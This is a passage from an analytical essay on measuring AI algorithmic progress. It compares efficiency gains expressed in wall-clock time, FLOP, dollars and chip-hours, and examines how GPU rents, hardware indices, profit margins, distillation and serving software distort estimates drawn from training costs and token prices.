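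The researcher Parker Whitfill estimates that wall-clock training time on fixed hardware has fallen by a factor of 707 since GPT-2. METR compares this with Gundlach's estimate that cost has fallen by a factor of about 75. The larger fall in time seems odd at first, because the cost figure includes savings from cheaper hardware and the time figure doesn't.

The estimates cover different periods. Gundlach's 75× is the fall in cost from $50,000 to $672, which ends in 2024, before almost all of the speedrun. Removing the gain from hardware leaves about 14×, or 12× if GPT-2 cost $43,000. Multiplying this by the speedrun's 31× extends the estimate to March 2026 and gives 370× to 430×. This combines results from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 124-million-parameter model, but it accounts for most of the gap to 707×.

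The baselines probably differ too. METR reports that Whitfill's total includes speedups from FlashAttention and BF16. It also reports that Whitfill and Gundlach find similar growth in FLOP efficiency, about 1.6–1.7× a year. Over seven years that compounds to between 27× and 41×, so the remaining factor of 17 to 26 in Whitfill's total must come from faster execution and anything else that rate excludes.

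Higher utilization alone can't explain the extra factor, but a change of number format could explain most of it if Whitfill's baseline runs old 32-bit code on an H100, whose peak speed is 15 times higher in BF16. GPT-2 would have gained less from that switch, because the TPUs it trained on already multiplied matrices in 16 bits. Better data could also explain part of the factor if Whitfill's yearly rate, like Gundlach's, excludes data improvements.

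METR's April 2026 note describes the 707× as a gain in wall-clock time, but its July note describes it as a cut of around 700×, due to algorithmic progress, in the compute needed for a GPT-2-level model. If the yearly rates in the April note are right, anyone who read the July figure as FLOP and multiplied it by growth in physical compute would overstate the FLOP gain by a factor of about 17 to 26.

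The choice of unit also matters for larger models. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* estimates that the compute needed to train a model at the level of GPT-3 has fallen by a factor of 170, while the hardware needed has fallen by a factor of 414, about 2.4 times as much.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives the main estimates for GPT-2-class models. "Equal-peak time" means chip time after adjusting for differences in peak speed. The FLOP ranges reflect 10 to 20 passes through GPT-2's training data.

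| Comparison | Unit | Period | Gain | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun | Wall-clock time | May 2024 to March 2026 | 31× | Loss, training data, eight H100s |
| Speedrun, latest record | Wall-clock time | May 2024 to October 2026 | 400× | Loss, training data, eight H100s |
| Speedrun, Gundlach's estimate | FLOP | 2024 to 2026 | About 28× | Loss, training data |
| GPT-2 XL replication | Dollars | 2019 to 2024 | 64–74× | HellaSwag score |
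| GPT-2 XL replication | Equal-peak time | 2019 to 2024 | 12× | HellaSwag score, peak FLOP/s |
| GPT-2 XL replication | FLOP | 2019 to 2024 | 3.6–7.1× | HellaSwag score |
| Nanochat | Dollars | 2019 to January 2026 | 590× | CORE score |
| Nanochat | Equal-peak time | 2019 to January 2026 | 94× | CORE score, peak FLOP/s |
| Nanochat | FLOP | 2019 to January 2026 | 22–44× | CORE score |
| Whitfill's estimate | Wall-clock time | 2019 to 2026 | 707× | GPT-2-level performance, hardware |

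## What else changes when training cost is measured in dollars?

The dollar cost of training can fall much faster than the FLOP required. The clearest early example is image classification. Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold reduction in the FLOP needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50. At almost the same accuracy, entrants to Stanford University's DAWNBench contest cut the training cost 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60.

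According to Hernandez and Brown, a dollar figure combines algorithmic progress, better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilization. Their FLOP count measures only the first. They don't divide the 184× among the four, but the contest's records allow a partial breakdown.

### The DAWNBench contest

*Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018), written by the organizers, describes the rules. Entrants competed on the time and on the cost of training a model to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet images outside the training set. Only runs on public cloud machines could compete on cost. Entrants could otherwise choose any chip, model, image size, batch size and number format.

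The two ratios cover very different periods. The $2,323 run dates from October 2017 and the $12.60 run from September 2018, according to Stanford DAWN's list of entries, so the 184-fold fall took 11 months. Hernandez and Brown date the cheaper run to September 2017. The contest's first round ended in April 2018, but the organizers reopened it that July with the same tasks and targets, according to Stanford DAWN's *Announcing Rolling Submissions for DAWNBench* (2018). Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to reach ResNet-50's accuracy fell at a similar rate to those needed to reach AlexNet's, which halved every 16 months. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes more than four years, and 11 months brings only a 1.6-fold fall.

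The starting cost is also uncertain. The organizers made two initial runs, and Hernandez and Brown started from the more expensive one. Starting from the cheaper run, which cost $1,113, would make the gain 88×. Both initial runs trained ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers as ResNet-50, the model in the $12.60 run. ResNet-50 was already two years old, so part of the gain came from switching to a smaller model that anyone could have used from the start.

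The list of entries also seems to contain a mix-up. Elsewhere in its results, Stanford DAWN prices a machine with one K80 GPU at $0.90 an hour, so eight K80s should cost about $7.20. But the initial run on eight K80s works out at $4.56 an hour, and the one on four M60s, another type of GPU, at $7.20. The costs are right if someone swapped the machine names, but if someone swapped the hourly rates, the K80 run cost $1,757, the M60 run cost $1,471, and the gain was at most 139×.

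The table shows how the cost fell from the initial run to the $12.60 run. The last three runs all used ResNet-50 on a Google Cloud TPU.

| Date | Model | Hours | Rent per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | ResNet-152 | 322.7 | $7.20 | $2,323.39 |
| March 2018 | ResNet-50 | 12.4 | $6.595 | $82.07 |
| April 2018 | ResNet-50 | 8.9 | $6.595 | $58.53 |
| September 2018 | ResNet-50 | 2.7 | $4.595 | $12.60 |

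The first step cut the cost 28-fold, but the chip, the model and the software all changed at once. From March to September the cost fell another 6.5-fold. Shorter training time accounts for a factor of 4.5 and lower rent for a factor of 1.4. Google launched the Cloud TPU at $6.50 an hour (AnandTech, *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform*, 2018), and a later price list, Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing*, gives $4.50. The remaining 9.5 cents an hour paid for an ordinary cloud computer alongside the TPU. Petrik (2018), in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, credits the speedup between March and April, also 1.4×, to a newer version of Google's TensorFlow software.

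On a server with eight V100s at $24.48 an hour, the training cost fell from $358.22 in January 2018 to $72.40 in April, and training time fell by the same factor of 4.9. The April run came from the research group fast.ai. Howard (2018) explains in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* that the group started the run on images 128 pixels wide instead of 224, which cuts the arithmetic per image to about a third, and also switched to 16-bit numbers. Only the smaller images reduce FLOP, so the 4.9× drop still combines savings in FLOP with faster computation.

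Progress was much slower after the first year. Over the next 18 months, the record fell from $12.60 to $7.43, where it stood when the contest closed in March 2020, according to Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*. That is a 1.7× reduction, or about 1.4× a year. Much of the 184× reduction therefore came from improving on a weak starting point, so it is a poor guide to how fast costs fall once developers have made the easy savings.

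The records also leave out failed attempts. When Coleman and colleagues repeated the leading entries five times each, one entry that used eight V100s reached the target in four runs. A developer who also paid for the failed runs would spend about 25% more per successful model.

### What does an hour on a chip cost?

DAWNBench priced every run at the on-demand rate, the hourly price of renting a machine without a commitment. fast.ai had actually rented spot instances, spare machines that the provider can take back at any time. Howard says these cost about a third as much, and the post's title puts the run at $25 instead of the official $72.40. Google won the first round at the official rates with a run that cost $49.30, but Howard says fast.ai's run was the cheapest at the prices the entrants actually paid.

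Large customers usually reserve chips for months or years at a lower rate. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, an account of the rental market in early 2026, reports that most rentals run for at least six months and that AI companies often book large clusters for four or five years. Providers seldom change their posted on-demand prices. When demand rises, they run out of chips, as they did in early 2026, so it may be impossible to rent chips at the posted price.

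A company that owns its chips can spread the purchase price over the hours it uses them:

cost per chip-hour = purchase price / (hours in the chip's life × share of hours in use) + power and upkeep

The hourly cost of a chip depends on how long it is assumed to last. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2025 at $26,000, excluding the rest of the server. Suppose the server, network and building raise that to $40,000, the chip is in use 80% of the time, and power and cooling cost 11 cents an hour. If the chip lasts four years, it is used for about 28,000 hours and each hour costs $1.54. If it lasts six years, each hour costs $1.06. The choice of lifetime is contentious. SemiAnalysis recalls that analysts criticized cloud companies for assuming six years, because they expected old chips to lose their value sooner.

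The table shows five ways to price the earlier example run, which takes 694 hours on an H100. The highest and lowest rents come from IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), and the contract rate comes from SemiAnalysis.

| Basis | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, on demand, July 2026 | $11.06 | $7,681 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $1,632 |
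| Ownership over four years | $1.54 | $1,069 |
| Cheapest marketplace listing, July 2026 | $1.38 | $958 |
| Ownership over six years | $1.06 | $736 |

The most expensive pricing method gives a cost ten times that of the cheapest, a difference about as large as two years of progress at 3× a year. The choice of method doesn't affect the estimated rate of progress if the analyst prices every run the same way and the gaps between methods stay constant. But if the analyst priced the old model at Google's on-demand rate and the new one at a one-year contract rate, the comparison would show a 4.7× gain even if the two runs were identical.

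### Rental prices from 2023 to 2026

H100 rents fell by more than half after 2023 as supply caught up with demand. IntuitionLabs cites an index from SemiAnalysis that combines rates from many clouds and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites a separate index from Silicon Data. Rents then rose sharply in 2026. Two of the figures for that year come from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power. The investor Tunguz and a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), cite them.

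| Chip and measure | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, SemiAnalysis composite | $6.62, late 2023 | $2.83, February 2026 | −57% |
| H100, Silicon Data | $3.06, September 2024 | $2.36, June 2025 | −23% |
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
| B200, Ornn | $2.31, early March 2026 | $4.95, six weeks later | +114% |
| H100, Ornn | $2.69, early August 2026 | $3.28, early September 2026 | +22% |

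The measures cover different parts of the market, so only the changes within a row are comparable. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in early 2026 to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. Memory chips also became much more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs rose. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, while AI companies renewed their contracts for older chips, which kept those chips off the market.

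Rental prices for old and new chips have diverged. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) found that the median on-demand rent of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while that of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The listings behind these medians change from month to month, so changes in the mix of chips and providers may explain part of the movement. EconoTimes reported that the implied B200 price reached $9.52 in the week to November 28.

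When training cost is measured in dollars, a GPU shortage can make algorithms appear to have regressed. By early September 2026, Ornn's B200 rate had reached $6.75 an hour, 2.9 times its level in early March. Suppose a developer trained a model in March with 1,000 B200-hours and trained it again in September. With the same program, the second run would cost 2.9 times as much as the first. With a program that needed half the FLOP, and therefore half the GPU-hours, it would still cost about 45% more.

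| | March | September, same program | September, half the FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Rent per hour | $2.31 | $6.75 | $6.75 |
| Cost | $2,310 | $6,750 | $3,375 |

When the same program runs on the same chip, its efficiency measured in dollars falls to about a third of its former level. The better program is 2× more efficient in both FLOP and chip-hours, but the bill is still 46% higher than in March. Even rapid algorithmic progress might not offset such a shortage, since six months of progress at 3× a year cuts the chip-hours needed by a factor of 1.7.

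A company that bought its B200s before the shortage would still have the same hourly cost under the ownership formula. But it would give up the higher rent it could now charge someone else for those hours, and economists would count that lost income as a cost of the run.

### Removing the effect of better chips

An analyst can estimate algorithmic progress from dollar costs by dividing the yearly fall in cost by the yearly rise in hardware price-performance. Epoch AI publishes two indices of hardware price-performance. One shows growth of about 30% a year at fixed precision, and the other shows growth of about 49% a year in bit-operations per dollar. The table compares how Epoch AI built the two indices.

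| | 30% index | 49% index |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Peak speed at one precision | Peak speed × bits per number |
| Price | An eighth of the price of an eight-GPU server | The chip or module alone |
| Chips | Leading data-center GPUs, priced at release | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending in each quarter |
| Inflation adjustment | Producer prices in the data industry | Consumer prices |

Suppose the cost of training to a fixed performance falls fivefold in a year. The residual, the part left for algorithmic progress, is

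5 / 1.30 = 3.8

5 / 1.49 = 3.4

At these rates, the residuals compound to 57× and 38× over three years. They still include changes in utilization because both indices use peak speed.

Precision explains only part of the difference between the indices. The GB300's peak speed is six times as high in 4 bits as in 16. Measured in bit-operations, it is 1.5 times as high, so an index that uses the 4-bit figure includes a gain that a developer training in 16 bits doesn't get. The indices also weight chips differently. The 30% index compares chips as they come out, while the 49% index follows what companies buy, so it jumps when spending moves to a new generation. The 49% index grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as companies bought Blackwell chips. With the same fivefold annual fall in cost, the residual would be 4.7× a year in the first period and 2.5× in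 the second.

The 49% average has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, which puts the residual between 3.7× and 3.0×. A longer comparison supports this average. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100, an NVIDIA chip from 2016, which works out to about 49% a year over nine years.

Older indices mostly use 32-bit speed. Epoch AI found that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, or about 33% growth a year. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses 32-bit speed and warns that modern AI training is faster because it uses lower precision. If developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic during the period, a 32-bit index would leave the whole speedup in the residual, including the part that came from the new 16-bit circuits.

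The fall in cost and the hardware index have to be either both adjusted for inflation or both unadjusted. Without the adjustment, Epoch AI's hardware figure drops from 49% to 45%. If the fivefold fall in cost is also unadjusted, the residual is 5/1.45, or 3.45×, instead of 3.36×. This correction is small for one year, but over seven years, as in the GPT-2 comparison, inflation of 3% a year would add up to 23%.

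**Sellers' margins.** A chip's price includes its seller's profit, so a price cut can look like better technology. Epoch AI uses the market price for NVIDIA's chips. Google and Amazon had not yet sold chips directly to outside customers, so for their chips it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.88 times the performance per dollar of an H100 in late 2025, and the GB300 gave 2.33 times. Part of that gap is NVIDIA's margin. If all spending went to GB300s and a fifth of it then moved to the TPU, the index would rise by 30% without any chip improving, which is as much as a year of growth in the other index.

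Neither index includes the margin that a cloud company earns on rent, and the 49% index also leaves out electricity and the rest of the server, so both are a poor match for costs based on rent. Epoch AI estimates that the purchase price of an H100 fell by only 13% from 2023 to 2025, from $30,000 to $26,000. In SemiAnalysis' composite, its rent fell by 57% between late 2023 and February 2026. If a developer had made the same run on rented H100s at both dates, the bill would have fallen 2.3-fold. About 27 months of growth at 30% a year would explain 1.8× of that, and the other 1.3× would look like algorithmic progress, although neither the chip nor the program had changed. Dividing each bill by the rent per chip-hour at the time avoids the error, but the result is then a measure of chip-hours.

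## What does the falling price of using a model measure?

Companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen by about 5× to 900× a year, according to published estimates. These rates reflect more than algorithmic progress, because the price also depends on the chips, the number of tokens a model uses and the seller's profit margin. The most thorough attempt to remove the effects of competition and hardware leaves a fall of about 3× a year, which still includes gains that a FLOP count would miss.

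### Token price, benchmark price and cost

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The token price is what a customer pays per million tokens, with separate rates for input (the text the model reads) and output (the text it writes). The benchmark price is the bill for running a model through a whole benchmark. The cost to serve is what the provider spends on chips. They are related as follows:

benchmark price = tokens used × price per token

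price per token = cost to serve a token / (1 − margin)

cost to serve a token = price per chip-hour / tokens per chip-hour

The margin is the share of the price that the provider keeps after paying for the chips. The number of tokens per chip-hour depends on the FLOP per token and on the chip's peak speed and utilization, as in training.

Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses a million tokens on a benchmark. A newer reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, costs $2 per million tokens and uses 10 million. The price per token has fallen fivefold, but the price of running the benchmark has doubled from $10 to $20. A provider can also halve its price by cutting its margin from 60% to 20%, with no change to the model, the software or the chips.

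### Token prices: 9× to 900× a year

In 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI measured how fast token prices had fallen at fixed performance. They picked a score that one model had been the first to reach, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Among later models that scored at least as well, they kept each one that was cheaper than all those before it. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices over time to get the yearly rate of decline.

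The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 40× a year. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×. Using only prices from January 2024 onward raised the median to 200×.

The fastest trends cover very short periods. The one near 900×, for the price of reaching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is based on four prices within seven months of 2024.

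| Release | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-4o | $7.50 |
| June | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6.00 |
| September | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 |
| December | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, is in the trend because it scored 53%, exactly the threshold. The standard error of such scores is around 3 percentage points, so it could easily have missed the threshold by chance. Without it, two later models would join the trend, DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the same method would give a price decline of about 150× a year.

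Epoch AI left out reasoning models because their token prices understate what they cost to use. For the remaining models, it compared six trends in token price with trends in the full cost of running the benchmark. Where the two differed most, the token price fell 400× a year and the cost of running the benchmark fell 200× a year.

Prices fall much more slowly when performance isn't held fixed. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-tier ones, which means they fell by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. The models in each tier keep improving, so customers get part of the progress as better answers instead of lower prices.

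### Cost-of-pass

A cheap model that usually fails may be a bad bargain. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore measured the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability of success

If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, the cost-of-pass is 8 cents. For each problem, Erol and colleagues take the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a human expert, and average these values over the benchmark. Between May 2024 and February 2025, this average halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics exam.

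Those halving times correspond to declines of 24.5× and 3.2× a year, but they apply only to the part of the cost above a constant floor. Erol and colleagues fitted a curve that declines toward that floor. If the floor is 20 cents, a cost that starts at $1.00 is still 60 cents after one halving time.

Including the human expert also means that the measure can fall mainly because models replace the expert, rather than because they become cheaper to use. If an old model solves five of ten problems for 10 cents each and an expert solves the rest for $10 each, the average cost is $5.05. Making that model ten times cheaper lowers the average by less than 1%. Adding a new model that solves four of the expert's five problems for $1 each lowers it to $1.45, even though the new model's attempts cost ten times as much as the old model's.

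The results fit this pattern. With only GPT-4o and the expert available, an AIME problem cost $14.01 on average, and most of that was presumably the expert's fee. With OpenAI's o3-mini instead, it cost $2.03. Reasoning models are expensive per token, but removing all of them from the comparison would make the AIME cost about five times as high.

Erol and colleagues also tested a prompting method that has a model estimate how many tokens it needs and then stay within that budget. Among the non-reasoning models, it cut the cost-of-pass by 50% on GPQA Diamond and by two thirds on a set of grade-school problems, with no change in token prices.

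### *The Price of Progress*

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate how much of the fall in the price of running benchmarks is due to algorithms. They recovered old token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models, and multiplied them by the number of tokens Epoch AI had recorded for each model on each benchmark. For each model they used the cheapest provider. The prices run from April 2024 to the autumn of 2025. The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models.

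They then fitted this regression:

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y/(1 − Y)). On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is about as large as one from 50% to 68%, which reflects how hard the last few points are to gain. With natural logarithms and time in years, the price at a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year.

The main results use only the Pareto frontier, which excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The table gives the yearly fall in price with 90% intervals. AIME here refers to a mock version of the exam.

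| Models included | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, all models | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) |
| Frontier, open-weight only | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) |
| All models | 3.8× (2.1–6.8) | 7.0× (3.7–13.2) |
| All open-weight models | 1.2× (0.6–2.4) | 2.7× (1.4–5.2) |

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the frontier estimate is 4.7×. It is based on only 13 prices, and its interval of 0.7× to 32× includes 1×, or no progress.

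These rates are far below Epoch AI's. Gundlach and colleagues say this is because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data start later, and they include many more models per benchmark.

Two corrections turn the fall in price into an estimate of algorithmic progress. The first uses only open-weight models, to limit the effect of competition, and the second removes the trend in hardware prices. The resulting estimate is 3.2× a year on GPQA Diamond, with an interval of 1.5× to 6.8×, and 3.3× a year on AIME.

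On GPQA Diamond, restricting the sample to models on the frontier changes the estimate more than either correction does. Across all open-weight models, the price fell by only 1.2× a year, which is less than the hardware trend alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers optimize for speed or for other abilities, so their models look expensive on any one test.

Selection probably also explains some of the gap. Suppose equally good models came out every month at random prices, with no trend. The first would enter the frontier sample whatever its price, and each later one would enter only if it were cheaper than every earlier one. The sample would still show falling prices. The cheapest option would get cheaper for customers, but that wouldn't be evidence that the technology had improved.

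### The hardware correction

Gundlach and colleagues take their hardware trend from Epoch AI and read it as a 30% yearly fall in cost at fixed performance, so they multiply the open-weight rate by 0.7. But the source, Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, reports a rise in performance per dollar. A 30% rise lowers the cost of the same performance by 23%, so the right step is to divide by 1.3:

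4.6 × 0.7 = 3.2

4.6 / 1.3 = 3.5

The error is small compared with the width of the corrected interval, which runs from 1.7× to 7.4×. Using Epoch AI's other index, which grows by 49% a year, would bring the rate back down to 3.1×.

A larger problem is that peak speed per dollar poorly predicts the cost of serving a model. *InferenceX v2*, a set of serving tests from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), compared NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell chips on a large DeepSeek model. Blackwell produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar when each user received 40 tokens a second, and up to 65 times as many at 116 tokens a second. Three years of 30% annual growth in peak speed per dollar would predict a factor of 2.2.

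Some of that gain comes from using 4-bit numbers and some from the fast links that join 72 GPUs in a rack. *InferenceX*, SemiAnalysis' running index of these tests, separates the effect of the number format from that of the chip in another comparison, between the B200 and the older H200. For the model GLM-5, the B200 alone gave about 1.2 times the H200's performance per dollar at peak throughput, and using the 4-bit version of the model multiplied that by a further 2.4 to 3.0.

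Token prices don't show which chips a provider used. If some providers moved to Blackwell before the price data end in late 2025, the 30% index removed too little, and part of the remaining 3.5× comes from hardware. Falling rents have the same effect. In Silicon Data's index, H100 rents fell at an annualized rate of 1.4× up to June 2025, although the chip was unchanged.

### The competition correction

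Anyone with enough GPUs can serve an open-weight model, so Gundlach and colleagues reason that competition keeps these models' prices close to the cost of serving them. Falling prices for open-weight models would then mostly reflect better technology, and the difference between their price trend and the trend for all models would indicate how much competition has lowered the prices of closed models.

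The ratio of the two rates is 1.15 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME. If the estimates were independent, the 90% interval for the ratio would be roughly 0.4 to 3.4 on GPQA Diamond and 0.8 to 8.2 on AIME. Both intervals include 1, so the data are consistent with competition having no effect or a large one. The sample of all models also includes the open-weight ones, which makes any difference between the two groups harder to detect.

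A separate analysis by score range gives some evidence that competition contributed to the fall in prices. Among models scoring 40–60% on GPQA Diamond, prices dropped suddenly when the analysis included closed models, but not when it covered only open-weight models. Better technology would probably have lowered open-weight prices too.

**Do open-weight prices track cost?** A constant margin would do no harm, because it drops out of a growth rate. What matters is whether margins changed between 2024 and 2025, and the direct evidence is thin. Patel and colleagues estimated the margin of one provider, Crusoe, on DeepSeek's open-weight model R1:

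| Per million tokens | Price | Estimated cost, at most | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.35 | $0.226 | 83% |
| Output | $5.40 | $2.955 | 45% |

Crusoe could have cut its price 2.6-fold before reaching cost, at Epoch AI's mix of three input tokens per output token. The estimate assumes efficient software on H200s and ignores idle time, so the true margin may be much lower. Still, open-weight providers may have been able to cut prices a lot without any technical progress.

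Gundlach and colleagues use the cheapest provider's price, which presumably includes a thinner margin. But the cheapest price can be below cost. They excluded prices of zero as promotional offers, though they would have kept a price slightly above zero.

Prices of unchanged open-weight models can fall quickly. In Epoch AI's data, the price of Llama 2 7B fell from $0.20 per million tokens in December 2023 to $0.13 in April 2024. If that pace had continued for a year, the price would have fallen 3.2-fold, as much as Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, an article on the price war between model providers, reports that the price of DeepSeek's V2 fell 46% shortly after its release. Since the models themselves did not improve, the cuts must have other explanations, which could include cheaper chips, better serving software or thinner margins.

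Observers disagree about how much shrinking profit margins contribute to falling prices. The investment firm a16z lists competition between hosts of open models among the main causes. Cottier and colleagues looked for signs of shrinking margins and found no clear evidence. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) nevertheless describes the price cuts as a sign of both a more competitive market and large gains in efficiency.

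In a hypothetical case where the margin on open-weight models fell from 60% to 20% over the 18 months of price data, that change alone would have halved prices, a fall of 1.6× a year. The table applies the different corrections to the open-weight rates.

| Correction | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Hardware, as published (× 0.7) | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Hardware, 30% index (÷ 1.30) | 3.5× | 3.6× |
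| Hardware, 49% index (÷ 1.49) | 3.1× | 3.1× |
| 30% index, margin falling from 60% to 20% | 2.2× | 2.3× |
| 30% index, all open-weight models | 0.9× | 2.0× |

Gundlach and colleagues compare their figure of 3× a year with the 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency that Saad-Falcon and colleagues found on fixed hardware from 2023 to 2025. If that gain is the total over two years, it is about 1.8× a year, and the result supports one of the lower figures in the table.

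### What does the remaining 3× contain?

Gundlach and colleagues describe the remainder as a reduction in the operations needed for a given problem, which would make it a FLOP measure. But several changes that lower serving costs leave the FLOP count unchanged or increase it.

| Change | FLOP per token | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation into a smaller model | Falls | Falls |
| Mixture-of-experts design | Falls | Usually falls by less |
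| Fewer bits per number | Same | Falls |
| Serving more users at once | Same | Falls |
| Speculative decoding | Rises | Falls |

**Distillation** means training a small model on the output of a larger one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes it as the main explanation of the 3×. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on their output improve too, and reach scores that once required a much bigger model. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the FLOP per token.

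The essay does not measure this effect, but the price data are consistent with it. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7 a year in the lowest. When a large, expensive model is the first to reach a score, distilling it can cut the price a lot, whereas small models could already reach the lowest scores at the start. Competition would produce the same pattern, since a company can charge more for an ability that no rival offers yet. Because the rates differ so much, the pooled rate also depends on which scores are in the sample.

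A fall in the price of using a model does not imply an equal fall in training cost. Distillation moves some of the cost from use to training, so the price of a small model's tokens may not reflect what it cost to train the large model it was distilled from. Training a small model for longer, which a16z lists among the causes of cheaper inference, has a similar effect. By the rule of six, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while training one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10²³. If the two perform equally well, the smaller model needs about a ninth as many FLOP per token in use but 22% more FLOP to train.

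In Gundlach and colleagues' data, mixture-of-experts models made up a growing share of the price frontier at higher scores, while dense models remained the best value at the lowest prices.

**Serving more users at once**, or batching, can lower costs more than any change to the model. To write one token, a GPU has to read all the model's active parameters from memory, but it can use each parameter it reads for many users. A model with 8 billion parameters in 16 bits fills 16 GB. An H100 reads about 3 trillion bytes per second, so one pass through the parameters takes at least 5.3 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip produces at most 188 tokens a second, and if it rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost at least $2.96. With 100 users, a pass takes about as long, if we ignore the memory that each conversation needs, so a million tokens cost about 3 cents, even though the FLOP per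 token are the same.

Batch size is limited because larger batches eventually make each user wait longer for each token. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 4.6 makes the opposite trade. According to Patel and colleagues, it delivers the same model at about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price, without new hardware. A price trend that follows the cheapest provider doesn't hold speed fixed, so a price drop that came from slower service would also count as progress.

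**Speculative decoding** uses arithmetic capacity that the GPU would otherwise leave idle. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes about as long as generating one token. The GPU does extra arithmetic on drafts that the large model rejects, but it reads the parameters less often. DeepSeek's R1 has a built-in version that needs no separate model. In one of Patel and colleagues' tests, turning it on cut the cost from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, a factor of 4.4, with no significant loss of accuracy. The gain is smaller for large batches, which leave less of the GPU's capacity idle.

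### The same model on the same chip

Serving benchmarks can isolate the gains from software. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes one that SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025 and runs every night on hundreds of chips. Each test fixes the model, the chip and the length of the texts, and varies how many requests the chip handles at once. This gives a curve of tokens per second per GPU against tokens per second per user. If the curve for one chip rises over time, the gain can't come from a better model, cheaper hardware or a thinner profit margin.

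The table shows gains from the two later editions. The R1 figures come from Patel and colleagues, and the rest come from SemiAnalysis' index. The MI355X is a GPU from AMD, NVIDIA's main rival.

| Chip | Model | Period | Gain in tokens per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | DeepSeek R1 | 4 months | None |
| GB200 | DeepSeek R1 | Just over 1 month | 1.2× |
| B200 | DeepSeek R1 | About 4 months | Up to 2× |
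| MI355X | DeepSeek R1 | Under 2 months | Almost 2× |
| MI355X | Kimi K2.5 | 25 days | 7.7× |
| MI355X | Qwen3.5 | 3 months | Up to 19× |
| MI355X | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 days | 110.5× |

The gain from improving software depends almost entirely on how well it ran at the start. Software for the H200 was already close to the chip's limit, so four months of work brought no gain. The first version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the MI355X produced only about 20 tokens per second per GPU. After 31 sets of changes, including a switch to 4-bit weights, it produced 2,256. Most of this gain came from fixing a very slow first version, so it could not be repeated the following month.

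The headline figures are also measured at the speed where the gain is largest. Qwen3.5's gain of up to 19× applies at one speed, while its peak throughput rose 4.9×, from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens per second.

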